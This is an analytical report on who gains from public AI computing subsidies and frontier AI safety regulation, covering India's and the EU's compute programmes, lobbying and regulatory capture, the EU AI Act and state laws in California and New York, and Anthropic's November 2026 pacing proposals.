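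The government chose the suppliers, and Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reports 14 approved providers at an earlier stage. That is enough for some competition, but the total does not show how the business was divided among them.

Start-ups and small businesses had at least 46 of the 190 projects that the mission had approved by March 2026, and government bodies had 78. Subsidy money was much more concentrated in 2025, the early phase for which figures by company are available. The start-up Sarvam received ₹987 million of about ₹1.11 billion, nearly nine tenths, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report reposted on a forum. Sarvam was the first company the mission chose to build a large Indian model, so its share probably fell as others joined.

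Sarvam's award also shows that the recipient of a subsidy can differ from the company that gets paid. The data-centre company Yotta supplied Sarvam's processors, and the government covered 40 per cent of the total computing cost of ₹2.47 billion. In return, the government expected to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, according to The Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's valuation of about $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

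The rate of a subsidy can favour richer firms. A developer with a 40 per cent subsidy must still pay the other 60 per cent, much as it would under a matching requirement. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed insider as saying that developers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt, would get their computing free, while other users would get 40 per cent off. Under such a rule, the chosen developers would need no cash for computing, but a firm that adapts somebody else's model would still have to pay 60 per cent of the price.

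The Indian government received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 in the first two phases, according to PIB, its press office. It describes all 12 developers as start-ups, though one is a research arm of Tech Mahindra, a large IT company. The programme has given some small developers computing power, but these figures don't show whether it has made them stronger competitors.

The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, is aimed mainly at researchers and educators. Federal agencies and technology companies contribute the computing, data and models. Any effect on competition would be mostly indirect. For instance, a researcher who learns to use one company's donated cloud service may choose it again after founding a start-up.

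### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU plans to support up to seven very large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. The terms are in the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body that buys Europe's public supercomputers.

The minimum size rules out small operators. The four medium-sized sites must each start with computing power equal to at least 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and expand to 75,000. The three large ones must start with 40,000 and reach 100,000. According to the tender, each site needs an estimated investment of €4 billion to €5 billion or more.

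Public money covers a modest part of the cost of each site. In the first phase, the EU will pay €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, and national governments must at least match it. The EU's payment can't exceed 17 per cent of what the consortium invests in computing infrastructure, so a consortium must invest at least €588 million to receive the full €100 million. Public payments start only when the site is operating, which can be 18 months after the contract, and continue for five years, so the consortium has to finance the site first.

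These terms favour companies that can raise billions of euros, but a large operator can still serve small customers. Training a large model requires many connected chips, so a small developer might benefit more from renting part of a huge site than from owning a small one. The payments also buy computing time for public bodies, researchers and small firms, including ready-made AI services for users without their own specialists.

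The largest American companies can benefit too. An organisation controlled from within the EU must coordinate each project, but global cloud companies can become "anchor customers" that buy capacity and sell services on it under their own control. A site may begin with only a few customers if it has a plan to serve more of the European market later. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the project but wants stronger safeguards on who may join a consortium.

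Much of the equipment money will probably go to American chipmakers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The Commission hopes that part of the procurement will go to European start-ups.

There are no data yet on who will gain. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026, and EuroHPC JU has extended the deadline for the medium ones to 4 February 2027.

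### When a computing subsidy helps the model provider

Some subsidies support developers that train their own models, while others reduce the cost of adapting a larger company's model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses the second arrangement mathematically. In the paper's analysis, a single provider owns a foundation model, and two identical firms pay to adapt it, then sell competing products such as legal assistants.

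The provider first sets two prices, one for fine-tuning (further training on a firm's own data) and one for each use of the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data to use, and finally the firms set their own prices. If α is the original model's quality and Vᵢ the amount of data firm i uses, its product has quality

qᵢ = α + Vᵢ

and, if it charges pᵢ while its competitor j charges pⱼ, its sales are

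dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

The two θ terms measure how readily customers switch firms over differences in price and quality. Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F × Vᵢ² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm c_V × Vᵢ².

A subsidy pays part of the provider's computing cost. The provider lowers its fine-tuning price, the firms use more data, and their products improve. Consumer surplus, the value consumers get beyond what they pay, always rises. But Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective only if consumers gain more than the government spends. That requires c_F + 2c_V to be below a certain threshold and the subsidy rate not to be too high. (Parts of the paper's policy discussion reverse this condition, but its formal results are clear.)

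The provider's profit always rises with the subsidy. The two firms may lose, because better products attract more use, which lets the provider charge more for each use. They lose if the provider's computing costs are high, since they then buy little fine-tuning and save little when its price falls.

The table shows how the gains divide when α and both θ terms are 1, c_F is 2 and c_V is 1.5. Its values are the results of the equations multiplied by 100.

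| | Consumer surplus | Provider's profit | Each firm's profit | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 58.0 | 152.3 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Subsidy for half the computing cost | 62.4 | 157.9 | 22.6 | 7.3 |
| Stronger quality competition (θ_q = 2) | 66.3 | 162.9 | 17.9 | 0 |

The subsidy costs 7.3 and gives consumers only 4.4, so it fails the paper's test. The provider gains 5.6, about half of all private gains. Those gains together exceed the subsidy's cost, but a government that wanted to help consumers or small firms might not be satisfied with that division.

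In the last row, the government has encouraged competition over quality, for instance by punishing false claims about AI products. Each firm uses 29 per cent more data to win customers from the other. Because both do it, neither gains an advantage. The provider almost doubles its fine-tuning price. Consumers get better products, the provider earns more, and the two firms make less profit. Qian and colleagues find that stronger quality competition always benefits consumers and the provider and always reduces the firms' profits.

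These results depend heavily on the assumption that there is only one provider. If two providers competed for the firms' business, each would have more reason to pass the subsidy on and less freedom to raise its prices. The model also assumes that the finished product costs the provider nothing to run, whereas real AI services cost a lot to run. And it doesn't allow new firms to enter at either level, so it can show who earns more from a subsidy but not whether the provider becomes harder to displace.

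A firm that can fine-tune an open-weight model on rented chips has an alternative that the firms in the theoretical model lack. If the government subsidises the chips and lets the firm choose the model, the firm can use the subsidy to leave a dominant provider. But if the subsidy covers only fine-tuning on that provider's own service, the firm loses it by leaving.

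## How AI companies influence the rules

Officials need technical advice to decide whether a computing subsidy covers any model or only one provider's service. Many of the people best able to advise them work for the largest AI companies. A rule can therefore suit those companies even if nobody bribes an official or asks for a favour.

### How rules come to fit large firms

An official who wants to require safety tests has to know which tests exist, what they cost and what they miss. Developers can provide this information from experience, but they also choose which facts to share. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer compares arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

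Officials may also copy what a careful company already does, because they can see that it works. Suppose one developer spends $80 million a year on safety testing and its main competitor spends $10 million. A law requiring everyone to follow the first developer's procedures would add nothing to that developer's costs and $70 million a year to its competitor's. If the competitor was testing too little, the law only removes an unfair advantage. But it could also shut out an entrant whose simpler model needed only $10 million of testing. The former staffer thought that large companies might want such laws because their competitors would have to spend more and they would not.

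Small firms can also comment on draft laws, but they need staff to read them. If each consultation takes a tenth of an expert's year, following 30 takes three full-time staff. Google can easily hire three people for this, while a ten-person start-up would need nearly a third of its workforce. The start-up could rely on a trade association instead, though two of the experts in the study thought large companies may have more control over these associations. Campaign groups are also short of staff. They make up 9 per cent of the members of JTC21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

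Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety is especially prone to capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few firms hold much of the power. Captured safety rules could harm smaller developers and the public. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they do not show that it has happened. High stakes also attract journalists, voters and rival companies, who make it harder for a developer to get its way quietly.

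In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) concludes that lawmakers should rarely write special laws for new technologies. Like Stigler, Dickinson expects large companies to shape such laws. Dickinson instead proposes relying mainly on general law, such as contract, fraud and compensation for harm, and letting courts apply it to new cases. But courts can favour large firms too, as the lawsuit that closed Ross Intelligence shows.

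### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only when it results in policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, lobbying is not capture if it fails or if it persuades officials to adopt a good policy.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews about regulatory capture in American AI policy. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with European and British policy experts. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

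They asked which channels of influence mattered most. The table gives the six that experts named most often, and donations for comparison.

| Channel | Example | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Persuading officials that regulation would help China win an AI race | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university research | 10 |
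| Information management | Withholding facts about training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles and events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Support for friendly candidates | 4 |

These numbers show what experts noticed, not how much each channel changed the law. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before AI companies and their investors started spending heavily on elections.

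Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought AI developers weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, given what Anthropic now earns. Another said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs. This is still true of ordinary compliance costs for frontier developers, but not for small firms that adapt existing models.

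*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law. The study does not measure how much capture there is, and news reports probably miss a lot of quiet lobbying. Still, it gives little support to the idea that AI companies mainly influence policy by asking for strict rules.

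Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build their own technical expertise, for example by fully funding NIST, the American standards agency. They also want independent funding and computing power for academics, tighter limits on officials who leave to work in industry, and more disclosure of lobbying, though most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough. Another proposal is to give groups outside the industry more access, particularly before officials write a first draft. That would help campaigners more than start-ups, which are part of the industry but may oppose what Google wants.

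### Drafting Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Euronews (2025) reports that the European Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code and that some 1,000 participants gave feedback.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The European Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a fair reason to consult them closely, since drafters need to know what developers can do, but a weaker reason to keep others uninformed. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, officials had promised to circulate minutes of these workshops but never did.

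Nearly half of the companies on the reported guest list were American. Other participants attended large meetings where they could not speak or type comments. They submitted questions in advance, and officials normally considered the ten with the most votes. Campaign groups had their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

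Microsoft and Google used identical words to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, which developers need not always assess. The third draft, from March 2025, made that change. It also softened a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets into "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. A request followed by the requested change is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but the drafters may have found the argument convincing or had other reasons.

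Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting of the code, according to Euronews (2025). The lead firm, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft. A professor of public management told the two groups that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. The consultants reportedly organised meetings and summarised comments. This is a smaller role than writing the code, but it can affect what the drafters read.

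Shortly before the code was finished, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral agreed to sign the final text, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

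A weaker code does not necessarily entrench the companies that weakened it, because lighter duties also make it cheaper for competitors to enter the market. But lighter duties for a developer can leave more work for the firms that build on its model. Suppose a developer could test its model for a certain risk at a cost of $5 million. If 100 customers must each spend $200,000 on testing instead, the developer saves $5 million and the customers spend $20 million. Customers have to do some testing themselves, since the developer of a general model cannot foresee every medical or legal use. But campaign groups objected to making these smaller firms solely responsible for assessing some risks.

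This arrangement may not make AI safer. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* uses a mathematical model in which one firm develops a technology and another adapts it. In this model, weak rules aimed mainly at the second firm can lead to less investment in safety than no regulation at all. Well-chosen rules that cover both firms can leave them both better off.

### Playing countries against one another

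Companies can also influence rules by threatening to leave the market. In a summary of their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade the rules, the government decides whether to enforce them, and companies may finally leave.

A company that earns €500 million a year in a country has no financial reason to leave over a rule that costs it €50 million. But the government may not know either figure, so it may not be able to tell whether a threat to leave is serious. Meta and Apple have made such threats more believable by delaying AI products in Europe. Few ministers would change a law to keep a start-up that made the same threat.

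Unlike a start-up with one office, a multinational can sometimes also choose its regulator. Under the GDPR, the privacy regulator in the country where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement.

A company doesn't have to be the largest to gain from this competition between countries. Lancieri and colleagues also say that Mistral partly captured the EU's rule-making. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in Mistral, lobbied for looser rules on models like its own. Mistral was a challenger to the American developers, and its appeal to national interest resembles how small refineries obtained generous oil quotas.

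If countries write different rules, a small developer may have to pay the fixed cost of compliance in each one. A company that asks for a single international standard could therefore be helping its smaller competitors, unless the standard is too expensive for them to meet.

### Campaign money on both sides

American AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation, and in 2026 they financed opposing political networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

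Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit in the second network, on condition that it not use the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Amodei called for binding rules on frontier developers in November 2026.

Both networks spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

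In the November elections, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Donations can still buy access to winners in safe seats or frighten legislators who want to avoid Bores's experience, and election results don't measure either effect.

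Before the elections, some executives who had backed Donald Trump's promise to leave AI alone changed their minds. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report that their companies now wanted a formal framework. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model, and the executives considered this improvised approach more damaging than anything the previous administration had proposed. They might have supported a predictable law even if it did not hold back their competitors.

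### What a company's support proves

People often infer that a rule must entrench a company because the company supports it. How much the support proves depends on how often companies support rules that do not entrench them. Let e be the chance that a rule entrenches the company, judged before anyone knows its position. Let a be the chance that it would support an entrenching rule, and b the chance that it would support any other rule. Once the company announces its support, the chance that the rule entrenches it becomes

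e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Suppose that a proposed rule has a 30 per cent chance of entrenching the largest AI developers, and that they support 80 per cent of the rules that would entrench them. If they support only 10 per cent of other rules, a rule they support has a 77 per cent chance of entrenching them. If they support 50 per cent of other rules, that chance is only 41 per cent.

Companies have enough other reasons to support regulation that b is unlikely to be very small. They may want to prevent a harsher law or many conflicting ones, reassure customers, or embarrass a competitor with a bad record on privacy. Public support can also be insincere. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

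A company can be both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because it can sincerely worry about safety and still profit from a safety rule. If its founders think AI is dangerous, they will probably spend money on testing before the law requires it. A later law then costs the company less than it costs its competitors, as it did for the developer that already spent $80 million. The company gained this advantage by acting on its concern, so the advantage is not evidence that the concern is insincere.

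Opposition to a rule does not prove that the rule would help competition either. Google keeps its advantage in search data without help from regulation, and it is fighting an order to share that data. If lobbying blocks a rule that would help entrants, that is also a form of capture, and it entrenches the incumbent. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* looks for this kind of influence by comparing the European Commission's plans to loosen privacy and AI rules with the industry's requests. Close matches suggest influence, but a government that already wanted less regulation might have proposed the same changes.

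A lasting fall in the number of new companies entering the market, compared with a similar market without the rule, would be much better evidence of entrenchment than any company's position on the rule. To show capture as well, an investigator would need to trace the harmful part of the rule to a company's influence, for instance through successive drafts and lobbying papers.

Officials can also learn about a company's motives by offering it two versions of a rule that protect the public equally well, one of which costs entrants much less. A company that cares only about safety has no reason to argue for the more expensive version. If a company does argue for it, officials should ask whether it has evidence that the cheaper one would let dangerous models through.

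## Who gains from safety rules for frontier models

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put their strictest safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Because these laws leave most small developers alone, they can protect the largest companies from small competitors only indirectly. They protect a leading frontier developer from its frontier rivals only if they slow those rivals more.

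### Whom the three laws cover

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. All three measure computation in arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

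If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ costs about $139 million. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, but a well-funded start-up could cross the European threshold and perhaps the American one.

The two states therefore add a revenue test. Most of the duties in their laws apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. In California, smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only large developers face the law's civil penalties.

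The EU has no revenue test. It also has a lower tier of duties for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidance, a model falls in that tier if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At the same chip prices, 10²³ operations cost about $139,000.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
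| Strictest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Main documents | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model |
| Testing | Model evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework | Risk assessments under the developer's own framework |
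| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American fines are trivial for a company that earns billions. The European fine is more serious and, like the GDPR's, weighs most on small companies. A company with €20 million in annual revenue could be fined three quarters of it.

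New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, asks Congress to go further than both by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

Congress has not overridden the state laws. An attempt in 2025 would have blocked state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a debate over federal pre-emption that was still going on at the end of November. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the main duties on general-purpose models.

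### What compliance costs

The best-known European cost estimates are for those high-risk uses. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, helped the Commission estimate in 2021 that a firm would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures that the draft law required, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, used this work to argue that a business with revenue of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or 4 per cent of revenue. CEPS replied that many firms already had a quality management system and wouldn't need another.

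Both estimates are older than ChatGPT, and neither covers a frontier developer's safety tests. They are a better guide to what a firm might pay if it builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model.

A frontier developer's largest compliance costs are probably specialist staff, outside evaluators and computing power for tests. If these came to $20 million a year, they would equal 2 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run and 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would spend 4 per cent of its revenue, and one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent. California exempts the smaller developer from most of the work, but the EU does not if the developer's model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

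The $20 million figure is invented, and the real cost could be several times higher for a developer that has to build a safety team from scratch. But a rule that delays a model by three months could cost a frontier developer far more than the paperwork, because a competitor might release a better model in the meantime.

### How the rules reach smaller firms

A law that covers only the largest developers can still change what their customers have to do. A developer with 15 days to report an incident needs to hear about it sooner, so it may require every business customer to notify it within five days. The developer may also forbid uses that would complicate its own risk assessment. A customer with ten employees then needs somebody to watch for incidents, even though the law doesn't cover that customer.

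Customers can gain too. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the firms that build on them, so each firm doesn't have to work it out for itself. Published test results also help small firms choose a supplier.

A firm that modifies a model can become its legal provider. Under the Commission's guidance, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 10²⁵, or about $14 million of computing at the earlier prices. A firm that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning is far below that threshold. The rule therefore affects only firms that do a large amount of further training, but these may include the start-ups most likely to challenge the original developer.

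Limits on open-weight models could harm small firms more than contracts or duties on modifiers. The EU excuses open-source developers from some documentation unless their model carries systemic risk. A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards. If a law makes the developer responsible for what users do with the model, it may decide to sell access instead. Every firm that would have adapted the model for free then has to pay a supplier, quite possibly one of the largest.

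### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Regulators could exempt frontier developers and regulate only the firms that adapt their models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, shows how this can both reduce safety and shift profit to the frontier developer.

In their mathematical model, the frontier developer is the "generalist" and the firm that adapts its system is the "specialist". The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist builds the system to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Either firm can walk away, but then both earn nothing.

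In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist's share of revenue is δ and the other constants are 1, the profits are

generalist: δ × β₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) × β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The table shows the results if the firms split revenue equally. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Rule | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
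|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Specialist must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Specialist must reach 100 | 29 | 100 | 41.4 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 50, specialist 100 | 50 | 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Without a rule, each firm contributes 25 to safety, so the product reaches 50. A minimum of 40 for the specialist is below that level, yet it leads the generalist to stop investing in safety, because the specialist must now reach 40 even without help. The generalist's revenue falls from 25 to 20, but it saves 6.25 in costs, so it ends up slightly better off. The specialist does all the safety work and loses most of its profit.

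In this example, safety falls whenever the minimum is between 37.5 and 50. Below 37.5, the generalist would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, and above 50, the law requires more than the firms would have achieved on their own. Laufer and his colleagues prove that such a range exists however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets some. The range is wider if the generalist gets more.

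A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the generalist then does just enough to stop the specialist from leaving and keeps all the profit. A rule that binds both firms makes the product equally safe and leaves both better off than with no rule. They need a rule to reach this outcome because, if the generalist voluntarily invested 50, the specialist would stop at 75 and the generalist's profit would fall to 12.5.

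In the model, companies therefore have an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation, since a law can hold their partners to promises that a contract might not. The model also shows why a large developer might prefer rules that apply only to its customers. With a minimum of 40, an added fixed compliance cost of more than 4 would drive a specialist out of the market.

The model has only one generalist, so the specialist can't switch to a competitor that invests more in safety. A real firm often can, and that would discourage a developer from cutting its own safety effort to nothing. The model also assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for that safety. The main lesson is a modest point in favor of the laws in force, which at least put duties on the frontier developers themselves, so those developers cannot leave all the work to their customers.

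### Amodei's November proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) describes them in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Whether these rules would entrench Anthropic depends largely on whether they slow the leading developer, the follower or both.

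Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. This would slow neither company much. It would cost the follower more relative to its revenue, and would cost Anthropic little extra because Anthropic already publishes such assessments. As an indication of the workload, Anthropic's June proposals would require a risk report at least every six months and a report on serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

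Mandatory testing by a government agency or a licensed organisation would delay every new model. If a test takes 30 days and testers are plentiful, each company loses 30 days and the gaps between companies stay the same. If one agency can test only one model at a time and three companies submit theirs in the same week, the last waits about 90 days. A first-come, first-served queue would favour the company that finished its model first, usually the leader.

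Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This should restrain the leader first, because it is the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability. But a follower that reaches the same ability later might have weaker safeguards, and the government could block its model after allowing the leader's. The leader would then have something close to a licence that the follower couldn't get. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, which would help a follower with few contacts in Washington.

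The evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. They need not slow a company down, but they would take up staff time, and a smaller company has fewer people to spare. The leading company and its smaller competitor would both worry about their secrets, though the leader has more to protect. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, so a legal duty would change less for Anthropic than for a competitor that has not.

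The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.

How much time this costs depends on how useful the new model is to researchers. If it makes research g times as fast as the old model does, a wait of W days delays the next model by

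W × (1 − 1/g)

as long as the work takes longer than the wait. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days costs the company 20 to 30 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which would cost it about five. If AI made research ten times as fast, the 60 to 90 days would cost 54 to 81.

If every company had to wait after each new model, a follower 90 days behind would stay 90 days behind. Anthropic's own wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with that wording would exempt a follower whose new model only matched an existing one. In the example, the follower would then catch up by 20 to 30 days with each generation. Legislators would also have to decide whether a competitor could buy access to the leader's new model and use it for research while the leader was still waiting.

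The last principle, moderating how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry, could have either effect. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and the follower's scores 80. A law that capped every model at 110 this year would hold back the leader while the follower caught up. A law that let each company improve by at most 10 points a year would protect the leader, keeping the follower 20 points behind for as long as the law lasted, even if the follower had found a way to improve by 25.

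OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to the first version on the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and Brockman suggested limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies having to prove that their safeguards work before they cross the next threshold. A shared limit lets followers catch up, but having to prove that safeguards work could put the leader ahead again if it has the largest safety team.

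Amodei's proposed measures against China are more one-sided, because they would slow the developers that are behind without restricting the leading American ones. To stop Chinese companies from overtaking American ones during a slowdown, he wants strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on Chinese use of foreign data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. These measures could also hurt small American firms, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If those models fell further behind, a firm that now adapts one for free would have more reason to pay Anthropic or OpenAI.

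National security may justify this harm to competition, but the harm is more direct than any from the first three principles.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March and still co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote the argument that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, but would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are making.

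The point about fixed costs is right, because it follows from the entry model described earlier. Whether the point about custom models holds depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and a bank that fine-tunes a small model to read invoices isn't using a frontier model. Lawfare, a site that publishes legal analysis, noted in January 2026 that Amodei had repeatedly argued for lighter rules on smaller companies away from the frontier. Sacks's objection would apply if Congress defined "frontier" badly, or if every customised version of a frontier model needed its own assessment.

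VandeHei and Allen offer a different reply, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the first reply. If small models are dangerous enough to regulate, their developers will have to pay the costs that Sacks describes. Supporters of the plan may eventually have to choose between sparing small firms and covering every dangerous model.

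Other critics want regulation but distrust the companies backing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit for two consecutive quarters. Karpf asks why the leading company should have so much say over how fast everyone moves. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Donald Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

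Anthropic could have predicted the accusations that it wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. When it published its June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that they would bring new accusations of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the first of the two pacing essays, mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation had already led to them.

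Amodei responds to Karpf that companies shouldn't control the pace at all. The second essay argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Amodei also admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to pull competitors towards safer practices, but also speeds up the whole field.

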